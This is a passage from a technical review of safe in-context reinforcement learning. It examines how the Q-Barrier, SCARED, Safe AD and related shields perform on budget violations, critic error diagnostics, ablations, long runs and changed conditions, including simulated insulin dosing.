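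The Q-Barrier's gains are clearest in SafeDarkRoom and Ant. In SafeDarkRoom, adding it to SCARED raised the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal from 62 to 90 percent and cut the cost by about half. The difference was largest under tight budgets. With a budget near 1, the agent with the Q-Barrier reached the goal in more than 40 of 50 episodes and met the average constraint. With SCARED alone, it reached the goal in fewer than 10, apparently because it had learned to be too cautious under small budgets. In Ant, the Q-Barrier raised the average return from 248 to 324 and cut the cost by 74 percent.

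In Point and Car, the Q-Barrier agent had higher costs than SCARED at first, but its cost was 25 percent lower from the third episode in Point and 20 percent lower from the second in Car. It also had higher returns, and in Car its success rate passed 90 percent by the fifth episode, about two episodes before SCARED's.

Yet over all episodes the average cost fell by only 2.1 and 1.0 percent, so higher early costs must have offset nearly all of the later savings. If the two analyses describe similar runs, we can estimate the extra early costs. In Car, a saving of 0.58 in each of the last 14 episodes adds up to about 8, so the first episode must have cost nearly 8 more than SCARED's for the overall average to fall by only 1 percent. By the same reasoning, the first two episodes in Point cost about 12 more in total. An average constraint allows high early costs if later savings offset them. But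 for a robot that a collision might disable, the first episode matters more than later ones, and SCARED would be the safer choice.

HalfCheetah is the exception to the gains in return. There, the Q-Barrier cut the average cost by 81 percent, but the return fell from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues describe this as a more conservative trade-off and connect it with unusually large prediction errors in that environment. It is hard to call it an improvement by their stated objective, which is to maximize return within the budget, because the agent gains nothing by staying further below the budget. SCARED's cost of 1.84 was already below the running tasks' average budget of 2.5, although it may have been too high when the budget was small.

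Costs were well below the budget in the search tasks too. The navigation budgets average 30, and both agents averaged costs between about 2.4 and 4 once they had some experience. These budgets hardly restrict the later episodes, so compliance there is weak evidence that a policy responds to its budget. Compliance in early episodes or under small budgets would be stronger evidence.

The Q-Barrier met the average constraint at most budgets but failed at those close to zero, where even a small critic error can lead to a violation. Only the running tasks had budgets below 1. An expected-cost limit is the same as state-wise safety only when the budget is zero. The experiments therefore support using the Q-Barrier to keep average cost within a moderate allowance, but they are evidence against using it where no unsafe state is acceptable.

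SafeMeta achieved a higher return than the Q-Barrier in HalfCheetah, but its average cost was about 6, against a budget of 1. Safe AD and penalised MAML either failed to reduce their costs consistently or lost much of their return.

The standard errors are small. In SafeDarkRoom, for example, the return is 0.898 ± 0.003 with the Q-Barrier and 0.625 ± 0.012 without it. But these errors measure the variation among 100 test runs, not how much retraining the networks from a different random seed would change the results. The horizons are also short, and both return and cost get worse in much longer navigation runs.

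### How often an episode exceeds its budget

Average costs don't show how often an agent exceeds its budget. Since costs can't be negative, an average of 0.87 limits how common high-cost episodes can be, but only loosely, as up to 17 percent of episodes could have a cost of 5 or more.

In a November 2026 study, Kwon and colleagues measured violations directly. They retrained Safe AD on the histories of their budget-aware teacher and compared it with A-Lag, the version whose multiplier changes after each episode, and with the Constrained Decision Transformer. They used three training seeds and modified the benchmark. SafeDarkRoom became a 13 by 13 grid with 50 obstacles, the shift in Point and Car was milder ($\alpha = 0.2$), and the budgets in the running tasks went up to 15.

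Safe AD performed much better with the new data. Its return in HalfCheetah and Ant, which had been below zero in every episode of earlier evaluations, averaged 207 and 351 over the last three episodes. In Car, where it had rarely reached the goal, it succeeded 49 percent of the time, but in Point it succeeded only 17 percent of the time. Much of Safe AD's poor performance against SCARED may therefore reflect the PPO-Lagrangian logs, which were poor training data, more than a weakness of imitation as a way to train a safe policy.

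The table shows how often two of the methods exceeded their budgets. The average overrun is the mean excess cost among only the episodes that went over budget, calculated by dividing the reported average excess by the violation rate.

| Task | Safe AD: episodes over budget | Safe AD: average overrun | Constrained Decision Transformer: episodes over budget | Constrained Decision Transformer: average overrun |
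|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 13.9% | 30 | 19.5% | 44 |
| Car | 20.7% | 28 | 27.0% | 35 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 20 | 23.9% | 85 |
| Ant | 35.6% | 6 | 36.4% | 111 |

Safe AD's average cost in Point was 10, well below the average budget of 30 (budgets ranged from 10 to 50). However, it went over budget in about one episode in seven, typically by 30.

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments. Its final return was also lower in four of them, by 18 percent in Ant and 5 to 7 percent in the other three. The cost advantage did not hold for all training data. When the team varied the share of strong and weak experts among the teacher's histories, A-Lag had the lower cost in 16 of 25 combinations.

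One measure of safety is not enough to compare A-Lag with Safe AD. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost but went over budget in 15.8 percent of episodes, compared with 12.3 percent for Safe AD. Its overruns were smaller, at about 13 instead of 20. In Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by 12 instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes was about the same. A-Lag's multiplier contributed to these less frequent but larger overruns. With the multiplier held at zero, 21.0 percent of Ant episodes went over budget, by an average of 7.4. With it switched on, 18.4 percent did, by an average of 12.1. Whether that is safer depends on whether the harm comes from crossing the limit at all or from how far the agent goes past it.

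Compared with a single fixed budget, varying the teacher's budget helped most in SafeDarkRoom, where it reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points for Safe AD and 9.7 for A-Lag. In Point and Car it nearly doubled the success rate, but in Point it also raised the cost of both methods, so more varied training data did not always produce a safer policy.

A-Lag's violations became less frequent and less severe after the first episode in every environment. Its multiplier starts at zero, so nothing corrects the policy until the first episode ends. As with the Q-Barrier in Point and Car, the record helps once it exists, but the largest harm occurs before then.

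Kwon and colleagues left SCARED and the Q-Barrier out of this comparison because both learn by interacting with the training environments, while Safe AD learns from fixed logs. So nobody has measured how often episodes under those two methods exceed their budgets on the modified tasks, or by how much. Moeini, Kwon, Zhang and Feng worked on all three studies, so the later results for SCARED and Safe AD are not independent replications. Moeini and colleagues have released their code, benchmarks and evaluation protocols, so another group could run an independent replication and record the cost of every episode.

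## Measuring the barrier's errors and testing its parts

The Q-Barrier's episode bound adds up errors that researchers can estimate only after the agent has acted. To estimate them, Kwon and colleagues ran the soft shield on 50 test tasks in each of the five environments and compared the frozen networks' predictions with what happened. They also removed or replaced parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

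### What the diagnostics measure

Two of the measurements concern the latent dynamics model. The latent prediction error is the distance between the latent state the model predicts and the one the encoder computes a step later. The induced value error is the resulting change in the lowest predicted cost among the next candidate actions, $|\hat V_{t+1}(f) - \hat V_{t+1}(z_{t+1})|$. It replaces the worst-case term $L\varepsilon$ in the theorem.

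The other two measurements are the critic error and the share of steps that pass the Bellman check, meaning that this error is virtually zero. Kwon and colleagues compute the error as

$$\Delta_t^{\text{diag}} = \big[\,s_C\,C_{t+1} + 0.999\,\hat V_{t+1}(f) - \hat Q^+(z_t,a_t)\,\big]_+ .$$

| Task | Latent prediction error | Induced value error | Steps passing the Bellman check | Mean critic error |
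|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.0025 | 0.360 | 72.2% | 67.19 |
| Point | 0.0077 | 0.085 | 89.8% | 0.248 |
| Car | 0.0091 | 0.097 | 89.8% | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0460 | 0.043 | 70.5% | 0.386 |
| Ant | 0.0048 | 0.051 | 89.9% | 0.719 |

These figures only approximate the terms in the theorem. The diagnostic discounts the predicted future cost by a factor of 0.999 and the theorem does not, but the difference is only about 0.01 per step for a predicted cost of 10. The units matter more, because the value and critic errors are in the critics' training units and Kwon and colleagues do not report the scale $s_C$.

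Some evidence makes 10 a reasonable guess for the cost scale, but it is still a guess. SCARED and the Q-Barrier both use the AMAGO software, which multiplies rewards by 10 by default. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), which uses the same software, applies such a scale only to the learning targets and reports its results in the original units. One of the Q-Barrier's training rules also compares a scaled cost with the budget times the reward scale, which makes sense only if costs and rewards have the same scale.

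The check is also fairly lenient because it uses the lowest-cost candidate for the next action, while the critics learn the average cost of the policy's own next actions. Even so, between 10 and 30 percent of steps fail the check.

HalfCheetah has by far the largest latent prediction error, but this probably does not explain the shield's caution there. Its induced value error is the smallest of the five, so the wrong latent states hardly change the predicted costs, and the deployed shield does not use the dynamics model. The large prediction error could still be a sign that the encoder represents HalfCheetah's movements poorly, but distances in separately trained latent spaces are hard to compare.

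### How loose the episode bound could be

In Point, the mean critic error and the mean value error add up to 0.333 per step, or 25 scaled units over a full episode of 75 steps. The next table gives the same sum for every environment, in scaled units and in units of cost, assuming a scale of 10.

| Task | Steps | Sum of errors, scaled units | Sum of errors if $s_C = 10$ | Budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
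| SafeDarkRoom | 30 | 2,026 | 203 | 1 to 15 |
| Point | 75 | 25 | 2.5 | 10 to 50 |
| Car | 75 | 15 | 1.5 | 10 to 50 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 86 | 8.6 | 0 to 5 |
| Ant | 200 | 154 | 15.4 | 0 to 5 |

With a scale of 1, the errors in Point allow an extra cost of 25, close to the average budget of 30. With a scale of 10, they allow only 2.5, and the bound might be useful in both Point and Car. In the running tasks, the extra cost allowed by the errors exceeds every tested budget even with a scale of 10.

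The full bound is looser than these sums because it also includes the selection gap, which Kwon and colleagues did not measure. They also did not report the bound's starting point, the lowest cost predicted at the beginning of an episode. The sums come from averages, so individual episodes can have much larger errors.

In SafeDarkRoom, the bound is useless at any plausible scale. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so the total cost of a 30-step episode cannot exceed 30. With a scale of 10, the errors alone add up to almost seven times that maximum.

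### Good results with a poor critic

SafeDarkRoom is nevertheless one of the two environments where the Q-Barrier did best. The bound cannot explain this result.

Kwon and colleagues point out that the SafeDarkRoom critic is very sensitive to small changes in the latent state. The measured ratio of the change in its predictions to the change in the latent state is 229, compared with 0.9 to 14 elsewhere. But they warn that this ratio can be large simply because the latent error in its denominator is tiny. The latent error changes the predicted cost by only 0.36, so replacing the predicted latent state with the real one would leave a mean critic error of at least 66.8. Almost all of the error therefore comes from the critics, whose predictions at one step are inconsistent with those at the next.

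Such a critic can still lead to good decisions, because the shield only has to separate acceptable moves from unacceptable ones. Suppose the remaining budget is 8. With a scale of 10 and SafeDarkRoom's factor of 1.25, the threshold is 100. The critics predict 5 for a move to a clear cell and 300 for a move onto a known obstacle, so the agent almost certainly takes the clear move. If the cheapest move from the next cell then has a predicted cost of 90, the critic error is about 85, which is above the SafeDarkRoom average. But 90 is still below the threshold, so the shield rightly lets the agent proceed again.

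A small Bellman error does not prove that the critic is accurate either. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed that value errors of the same sign on the two sides of the Bellman equation largely cancel. In their experiments, networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had smaller Bellman errors but worse value estimates than networks trained by an iterative method.

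The same cancellation affects the Q-Barrier's diagnostic. If an otherwise perfect critic in Point always predicted 10 scaled units too low, the critic error would be only 0.01 at each step before the last. At the last step, where no later prediction cancels the mistake, it would be 10. The mean over 75 steps would be 0.14, lower than the 0.248 that Kwon and colleagues measured. Conversely, a critic that predicted 1,000 units of cost in every situation would pass the Bellman check whenever a step's cost was 1 or less, but the shield would treat every action as far over budget.

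A more direct test would compare each prediction with the cost the agent later incurred and check whether the critics rank the available moves correctly, but the diagnostics do neither.

### How often the agent takes an action that fails the check

The soft shield can choose an action with a negative margin, either because no candidate passes or because it happens to pick a failing one. Kwon and colleagues counted both these choices and the steps at which no candidate passed. The last two columns of the table cover only decisions made before the agent exceeded its budget.

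| Task | Chosen action fails, all decisions | Chosen action fails, within budget | No candidate passes, within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1.6% | 0.9% | – |
| Point | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ant | 4.5% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 25.8% | 22.5% | 20.7% |

The last two columns are nearly equal. If the two sets of measurements describe similar runs, the agent took failing actions in HalfCheetah mostly because no candidate passed. It chose a failing action over an available passing one in only about 2 percent of decisions there, and in well under 1 percent in Point, Car and Ant. The soft shield therefore lets few such actions through.

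These rates use the deployed margin, which includes an extra allowance, so an action fails in HalfCheetah only if its predicted cost is more than 25 percent above the remaining budget. Actions predicted to exceed the budget by less than that pass, so the share predicted to exceed the remaining budget is at least as high as the table shows and may be much higher. The predictions may also be wrong, so passing or failing does not establish whether an action is safe.

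Sampling more candidate actions does not help HalfCheetah. At least one candidate passes in 78.5, 79.7, 79.3 and 79.5 percent of decisions with 1, 4, 8 and 16 candidates per step, respectively. With eight candidates, all of them fail in about one decision in five, whereas this would happen about five times in a million if each failed independently with a probability of 21.5 percent. The failures must therefore be correlated, either because the policy proposes nearly identical actions or because the critics predict high costs whatever the robot does next.

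The problem probably lies in the HalfCheetah critics or in the actions the policy proposes, because Ant has the same range of budgets and the same factor, yet only 2.6 percent of its decisions have no passing candidate. Small budgets might still contribute. If the HalfCheetah critics never predicted a remaining cost below 1.25, every candidate would fail whenever the remaining budget was below 1. Results broken down by remaining budget would help to separate these explanations.

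The failure rate may also explain why the HalfCheetah agent earns so little reward. In a fifth of its decisions, every option appears to exceed the threshold, and the shield pushes the agent towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Those actions usually slow the agent down, in a task that rewards running faster. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues describe excessive caution as a common problem in safe exploration. They propose adjusting a critic's conservatism according to its uncertainty, whereas the Q-Barrier always uses the highest of its four predictions.

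### Why hard filtering raised cost in HalfCheetah

The comparison between soft and hard filtering is the best-controlled test, because both versions use the same trained networks and differ only in how they choose among the candidates. In SafeDarkRoom, the hard shield had slightly lower cost and return. Most other environments showed little difference. In HalfCheetah, however, the hard shield had a higher return and a higher cost, although it is supposed to be stricter.

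Kwon and colleagues attribute this to errors near the threshold. Suppose one action passes by 0.1 because the critics underestimate its cost, and another fails by 0.1 because they overestimate it. The hard shield always takes the first action. The soft shield, starting from equal weights, takes it only 52 percent of the time, so it acts on the error less often.

The failure rates suggest that the hard shield's fallback matters more. When at least one candidate passes, the soft shield already takes a passing action almost every time, so the two rules should behave much alike. They differ more when no candidate passes, because the hard shield takes the action with the lowest predicted cost while the soft shield still gives the others some probability. No candidate passes in about 21 percent of HalfCheetah's decisions and in at most 3 percent in the other continuous tasks, which fits with only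 HalfCheetah showing a marked difference. If the critics rank the actions badly, always taking the one with the lowest predicted cost can raise the actual cost.

Tests with 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates support this explanation. In Point and Car, the number of candidates made little difference under either rule. In HalfCheetah and Ant, more candidates consistently raised both return and cost under the hard rule. Kwon and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the larger action spaces of the running robots, where a small sample may miss safe actions with high rewards.

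If some candidates pass, the hard shield picks one at random. Since the candidates are independent draws from the same policy, the chosen action has the same distribution whether there were 4 or 32. Extra candidates can change behaviour only by making it more likely that at least one passes, or by giving the fallback more predictions to choose from. Pass rates hardly changed between 1 and 16 candidates, so if the same was true under the hard rule, the fallback is the more likely cause. The lowest of 32 noisy predictions is more likely to be a serious underestimate than the lowest of 4. An action whose cost the critics underestimate may well be a fast one, which would raise both return and cost.

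This is an inference from aggregate figures. Replacing only the fallback, for example with a random choice among the candidates, would test it directly.

### Removing parts of the system

Kwon and colleagues tested the main components in SafeDarkRoom.

| Version | Return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full Q-Barrier, four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Two critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| One critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
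| Barrier without dynamics learning | 0.770 | 1.747 |
| Dynamics learning without barrier | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| SCARED, with neither | 0.625 | 1.660 |

The barrier and dynamics learning each raise SCARED's return when used alone, but they also raise its cost, by 0.09 and 0.34 respectively. If these effects added up, the full system would have a cost of about 2.09, but its cost is 0.92, so the improvement in safety depends on combining the two. A likely reason is that dynamics learning gives the critics a better description of the task, which improves their predictions, and the barrier uses those predictions to make safer choices.

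The test cannot show which part of dynamics learning helps. Removing dynamics learning also removes its training objectives, which include predicting the next reward and cost. Those predictions might be enough to improve the encoder, even without a model of the next latent state. The barrier's role is also hard to isolate, because in SafeDarkRoom the shield selects actions during training too. An agent trained without the shield would learn from different data as well as act differently at deployment.

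Even one critic improved on SCARED in both return and cost, so the benefit does not come only from taking the highest of several predictions. Return rose steadily with more critics, but cost was higher with two critics than with one. The standard errors of about 0.04 again leave out variation between training runs, so a difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. The number of critics affects both how the critics learn and how the shield acts, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

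A separate diagnostic keeps the trained critics fixed and compares their average prediction with their highest. Using the highest prediction reduced the mean critic error from 169 to 67 in SafeDarkRoom, from 11.0 to 0.10 in Car and from 1.09 to 0.72 in Ant. It raised the error from 0.05 to 0.25 in Point and from 0.26 to 0.39 in HalfCheetah. The error can rise because the shield also uses the highest prediction at the next step. If the critics' predictions differ more at that step, the predicted future cost increases by more than the current prediction. This comparison isolates the effect on the Bellman check but does not measure return or cost.

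### Checking the budget or simply penalising cost

A simpler shield could ignore the budget and always favour actions with low predicted costs. Kwon and colleagues compared the two rules in SafeDarkRoom, with a setting $\beta$ for their strength:

$$w_{\text{barrier}}(a) = \pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\beta[\hat Q^+(a) - T_t]_+}, \qquad w_{\text{penalty}}(a) = \pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\beta \hat Q^+(a)},$$

where $T_t$ is the threshold based on the remaining budget. Take three actions with predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. If the threshold is 10, all three fit and the barrier leaves the probabilities alone. With $\beta = 1$, the plain penalty changes them to 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, so the agent avoids costs that the user has allowed. If the threshold is below 2, every action exceeds it and the two rules give identical probabilities.

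Kwon and colleagues trained a separate model with each rule at $\beta = 1$, without the extra representation losses, and then varied $\beta$ at test time.

| $\beta$ | Barrier: return | Barrier: cost | Penalty: return | Penalty: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.780 | 1.816 | 0.647 | 2.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 1.800 | 0.644 | 1.972 |
| 1 | 0.769 | 1.750 | 0.633 | 1.833 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 1.489 | 0.590 | 1.633 |
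| 5 | 0.382 | 1.057 | 0.434 | 1.379 |
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.948 | 0.128 | 0.859 |

Neither rule is better on both return and cost at every strength. At $\beta = 5$, the penalty has a higher return than the barrier but also a higher cost. Comparing the rules at equal cost is more informative. The penalty's cost of 1.379 at $\beta = 5$ lies between the barrier's costs at $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 5$. Linear interpolation between those two barrier results gives a return of about 0.54 at that cost, compared with 0.43 for the penalty. The barrier also has the higher return at the other costs that both rules reach, although its advantage is small at the lowest ones.

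Accounting for the budget therefore seems to help in SafeDarkRoom. But each rule had its own trained model, so part of the difference may come from training. Testing both rules on one frozen model would isolate the effect at run time.

The same figures show that a stronger shield achieves little by itself. Raising $\beta$ to 10 lowers the barrier's cost to 0.948, but the agent reaches the goal in only 22 percent of episodes. The full Q-Barrier, which adds the representation losses, has a similar cost of 0.920 and reaches the goal in 90 percent of episodes.

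## Longer runs, changed conditions and frozen models

The benchmark runs last 10 to 50 episodes, and the task stays the same throughout. A deployed robot may work for much longer, and the hazards around it may move. Since its weights are frozen, its behavior can be corrected only through the context, the remaining budget or a shield.

### Runs beyond the training length

Kwon and colleagues tested the Q-Barrier on runs longer than the histories it was trained on. In SafeDarkRoom, they trained one policy on contexts of 300 steps, about 10 episodes, and another on 1,500 steps, about 50 episodes. They ran both for 50 episodes with a window of 1,500 steps. In Point and Car, they ran policies trained on 1,500 steps, about 20 episodes in those tasks, for 100 episodes. The window stayed at 1,500 steps and dropped the oldest steps as new ones arrived.

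| Task and training context | Episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom, 300 steps | 10 | 0.834 | 1.148 |
| SafeDarkRoom, 300 steps | 50 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
| SafeDarkRoom, 1,500 steps | 10 | 0.751 | 2.384 |
| SafeDarkRoom, 1,500 steps | 50 | 0.980 | 0.617 |
| Point, 1,500 steps | 20 | 0.642 | 1.736 |
| Point, 1,500 steps | 100 | 0.339 | 11.546 |
| Car, 1,500 steps | 20 | 0.911 | 1.445 |
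| Car, 1,500 steps | 50 | 0.039 | 0.203 |
| Car, 1,500 steps | 100 | 0.045 | 2.343 |

At episode 10 in SafeDarkRoom, the policy trained on short contexts had a higher return than the one trained on long contexts, and less than half the cost. This may be because a policy trained over ten episodes gains most by learning quickly, while one trained over fifty has time for a longer search. By episode 50, however, the short-context policy's cost had quadrupled and was more than seven times that of the other policy. Anyone choosing between them for a long deployment from a test that stopped at episode 10 would have picked the wrong one.

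In Point, the cost rose more than sixfold to 11.5, and the success rate fell by about half. That cost is still well below 30, the average budget in the main navigation tests, so comparing average cost with average budget could fail to reveal the decline.

Cost needs to be read together with return, as the Car results show. Car's cost at episode 50 is the lowest in the table, but the robot reached the goal in only 4 percent of runs. A robot that hardly moved from the mostly clear centre would have a low cost, but the published figures do not show whether this happened. By episode 100 the cost had risen again and the return had not recovered.

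### Why a fixed window did not prevent the decay

In SafeDarkRoom, the policy trained on 300 steps had to process contexts up to five times as long as any in its training. The extra length alone may explain its decline. Running the same policy with a 300-step window would test this, but Kwon and colleagues report results only for the 1,500-step window.

In Point and Car, the input never exceeded the training length, so extra length can't explain the decline. Kwon and colleagues conclude that staying within this length is not enough to sustain performance. They did not test possible causes of the decline.

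One possible cause is that the window's contents can differ from those in training even when its length does not. In SCARED's training loop, the whole history of a task fits into the window, so every context begins with the agent's first episode. If the Q-Barrier's training did the same, its network was never trained on a context that began in the middle of a task. In the longer runs, the window starts to lose the first episode after 1,500 steps, which is after episode 20 if every episode lasts the full 75 steps, or after episode 50 if the robot reaches the goal in 30 steps on average.

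The agent may also lose evidence that it still needs. Suppose it hits an obstacle in episode 2 and avoids it from then on. Later episodes contain no new collisions with the obstacle, so when the first collision drops out of the context window some twenty episodes later, nothing in the context records the obstacle any more. The agent can still repeat its successful route, but if it leaves that route, it may hit the obstacle again.

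Failures could also lead to more failures, because the policy's own behaviour fills its context. Each failed episode displaces an older one, and once no successful episode remains in the window, the agent has to find the goal again with only failures in its context. Such contexts were probably rare so late in a training run. This could produce an abrupt collapse like the one in Car. The shield may offer little protection, because its cost critics and the policy use the same encoded context and could get worse together.

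These explanations lead to different tests. Keeping the first few episodes permanently in the window would show whether lost evidence matters. Giving the policy a window cut from the middle of another agent's successful run would show whether an unfamiliar starting point is enough to disrupt it. Clearing the context every 20 episodes would restore the conditions of training, but the agent would repeat its unsafe first episodes each time.

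### How much history each method can use

Moeini and colleagues found that longer contexts helped SCARED but harmed Safe AD in SafeDarkRoom. They tested SCARED with contexts of 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps, and Safe AD with 100, 500 and 1,000. SCARED performed poorly with short contexts. They suggest that it is hard to learn from a fixed set of logs how early actions affect much later results, whereas SCARED can learn this by acting in the training tasks.

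The two methods also use different context windows in training. Safe AD is trained on short segments of long learning histories, so most of its training contexts begin in the middle of a task. A rolling window therefore resembles Safe AD's training contexts but may differ from SCARED's. This could make Safe AD less prone to decay in long runs, but Moeini and colleagues did not test it in such runs.

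The same difference makes the result for SCARED's shortest context harder to interpret. A window of 150 steps covers five full episodes, so a 50-episode test continues long after the window has filled. The policy may have done badly because it had too little information, or because its performance decayed in the same way as the Q-Barrier's in Point and Car.

### Longer histories and frozen features in BarrierFormer

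A transformer can also learn to satisfy a barrier condition, so no shield has to run at deployment. In *BarrierFormer*, Chauhan and Garg (2026) trained such a policy for simulated robots that must reach a goal among obstacles they can sense only at short range. The transformer reads the last 12 observations and the actions between them. It then adjusts the command of a simple goal-seeking controller and predicts how the robot will move.

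During training, the system uses these predictions to look six steps ahead, and a learned barrier function scores each predicted observation. An optimiser, which uses the simulator's exact dynamics, searches for the smallest change to the controller's commands that satisfies the barrier condition at all six steps. The policy learns to imitate the first corrected command. For a point robot that accelerates in two dimensions, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 84.4 percent with a one-step horizon to 91.7 percent with three steps and 100 percent with six.

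Chauhan and Garg also tested whether a longer history improves the predictions. They drove the point robot with commands unlike those in training, such as random and sinusoidal signals, and predicted 32 steps ahead. Extending the history from 12 to 32 observations reduced the average error by about 46 percent, from 0.00615 to 0.00333. For commands from ordinary controllers, the errors were similar: 0.00321 with the short history and 0.00341 with the long one. When the command was zero throughout, the error was about 0.011 with either history.

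These are prediction errors, and all the collision results come from the 12-observation version. The point robot's next state depends only on its present position, velocity and command, which the network already receives. The longer history made the network's predictions more accurate, but it did not reveal a hidden task, as earlier episodes can in ICRL.

BarrierFormer first learns to predict motion and imitate existing controllers, and then trains with the barrier. In an ablation, Chauhan and Garg froze the transformer and the dynamics model after the first phase, so only the barrier function and the output layers that choose actions could still learn.

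| Robot | Safe episodes, frozen | Safe episodes, full training | Safe and reached goal, frozen | Safe and reached goal, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 90.6% | 100% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| Car | 82.3% | 97.9% | 80.2% | 93.8% |
| Drone | 93.8% | 94.8% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

Each figure comes from 96 episodes, so the difference in safety for the drone is only one episode. The safety losses for the other two robots are much larger.

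Chauhan and Garg give two explanations. As the policy learns, its actions differ more from those in the first phase, so a frozen dynamics model predicts their effects less accurately. The frozen transformer also keeps the features it learned for prediction and imitation, which may leave out what matters for safety. The ablation froze both parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Training the frozen transformer with exact predictions from the simulator would remove the first problem and isolate the second.

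Both versions of BarrierFormer have fixed weights at deployment, so this ablation does not show that freezing weights at deployment makes an ICRL policy unsafe. The damage came from freezing the transformer before it had learned about safety, whereas SCARED and the Q-Barrier train their encoders with cost signals before freezing them. BarrierFormer's history also covers only about a third of a second and contains no rewards, costs or earlier episodes. Still, a shift in actions could also affect the Q-Barrier, because its shield can lead the agent into situations that were rare in the training data.

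Without retraining, the BarrierFormer policy kept the point robot safe in every episode when the robot moved at 0.8 to 1.2 times the expected speed, although only 80 percent of episodes reached the goal in time at the slowest speed. The policy was less safe when random disturbances shifted the robot's position at each step. With a standard deviation of 0.02, 90.6 percent of episodes were safe. At 0.04, close to the robot's radius of 0.05, only 54.2 percent were.

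### Policies tested on new patients

Changed dynamics are a particular concern in medicine because people respond differently to the same dose, and a controller can't observe the difference directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this with simulated diabetes patients. Their policies recommend insulin doses and meals using glucose readings, insulin still active in the body and recent meals. These are ordinary safe reinforcement-learning policies, so they do not learn a new patient's physiology from earlier episodes.

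For each combination of eight training algorithms, three treatment settings and three age groups, the team trained a policy on one patient in one-day episodes. They then tested it on nine others for seven simulated days, without changing its weights. The safety limits required glucose to be between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80 percent of the time, and a risk index that penalises dangerously low and high glucose to be below 5.

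Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on average for the training patients, but none met either limit for the new patients. The share of time those seven kept glucose in range fell from 83 to 89 percent in training to between 74 and 78 percent, and their risk scores rose by 1.6 to 2.8. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did poorly on both groups, keeping glucose in range less than 40 percent of the time.

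The study shows that a policy can satisfy its constraints in training and lose its safety margin when only the patient's physiology and the length of the run change. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, since an ICRL policy would normally train on many. The longer runs may also have contributed to the loss, if the scores for the training patients come from one-day episodes. The study therefore does not measure how an in-context learner would perform.

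The team then added a shield that adapts to each patient. It combines several frozen models of glucose dynamics, weighting them to fit the patient's data, much as the function encoder does for robots. For each of the policy's preferred actions, the shield predicts glucose over a fixed horizon. It penalises actions that would take glucose too close to the upper limit or below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the lower clinical limit. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates, regardless of the prediction.

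The team switched the predictive check off for glucose between 60 and 80, because small errors there had caused repeated unnecessary corrections. The policy therefore acts without the check at some levels that already count as low. Under the shield's theorem, if an action passes the check and the model overestimates glucose by no more than 10 with probability $1-\alpha$, glucose stays above 70 over the prediction horizon with at least that probability. But the penalties are soft, so the agent can still take an action that fails the check.

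The shield helped most policies. The table summarises the results for the eight algorithms in each treatment setting.

| Setting | Change in time in range, percentage points | Algorithms meeting both limits without shield | Algorithms meeting both limits with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2 with pump | +2.0 to +14.2 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Type 2 without pump | +0.7 to +11.8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

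Even with the shield, 10 of the 24 average results failed at least one limit. Among patients without a pump, glucose became more variable under three algorithms, although it was in range more often. The shield could do little for PCPO because it only reweights actions that the policy proposes. A shield with fixed rules could do better for such a poor policy, but it often made control worse with most other policies. A large insulin correction could push glucose too low, which triggered a meal that raised it again.

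The patient's parameters stay constant in these tests, so recent data still describe that patient reliably. The team warns that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the predictions. The shield would then be relying on a recent but outdated description of the patient.

### When the hazards change during deployment

An ICRL agent has the same problem if an obstacle moves or a speed limit changes after the agent has built up a context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* treats this as a question of which parts of the context are still valid. More experience normally means more evidence in a fixed task, but experience from before a change can be misleading afterward. It can become useful again if the old conditions return.

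Take the uniform grid with 25 obstacles among 80 cells, and suppose that before each episode there is a 5 percent chance of an entirely new layout. The agent last found a certain cell clear ten episodes ago. The chance that the layout has changed since then is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 percent, so the chance that the cell is now hazardous is

$$0.40 \times \frac{25}{80} = 0.125.$$

Training only on fixed layouts does not reward a policy for learning this calculation, so the policy may treat the cell as safe. Conversely, if the cell had an obstacle ten episodes ago, there is a 28 percent chance that it is now clear, so an agent that permanently avoids it may give up a useful route.

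A single collision in a cell that the agent previously found clear shows that the layout has changed and that every entry from before the change is out of date. An agent could learn to discard those entries, but only if its training included such changes. SCARED and the Q-Barrier kept each task fixed during both training and testing, so the results do not show whether either method can recover after a hazard moves.

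Ten full episodes after a change in Point, half of a 1,500-step window would still describe the old layout. A shorter window would drop the outdated observations sooner, but it would also drop observations of hazards that haven't moved. No fixed length solves both problems, because an observation's age does not determine whether it is still true. The survey therefore gives much of its attention to how a system selects, compresses, retrieves and discards its records.

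Moving a hazard affects the Q-Barrier's predictions, but its remaining budget still falls with every actual cost. The shield would therefore become stricter after a collision, even if its critics predicted the next collision badly. A-Lag would also react, but only from the next episode.

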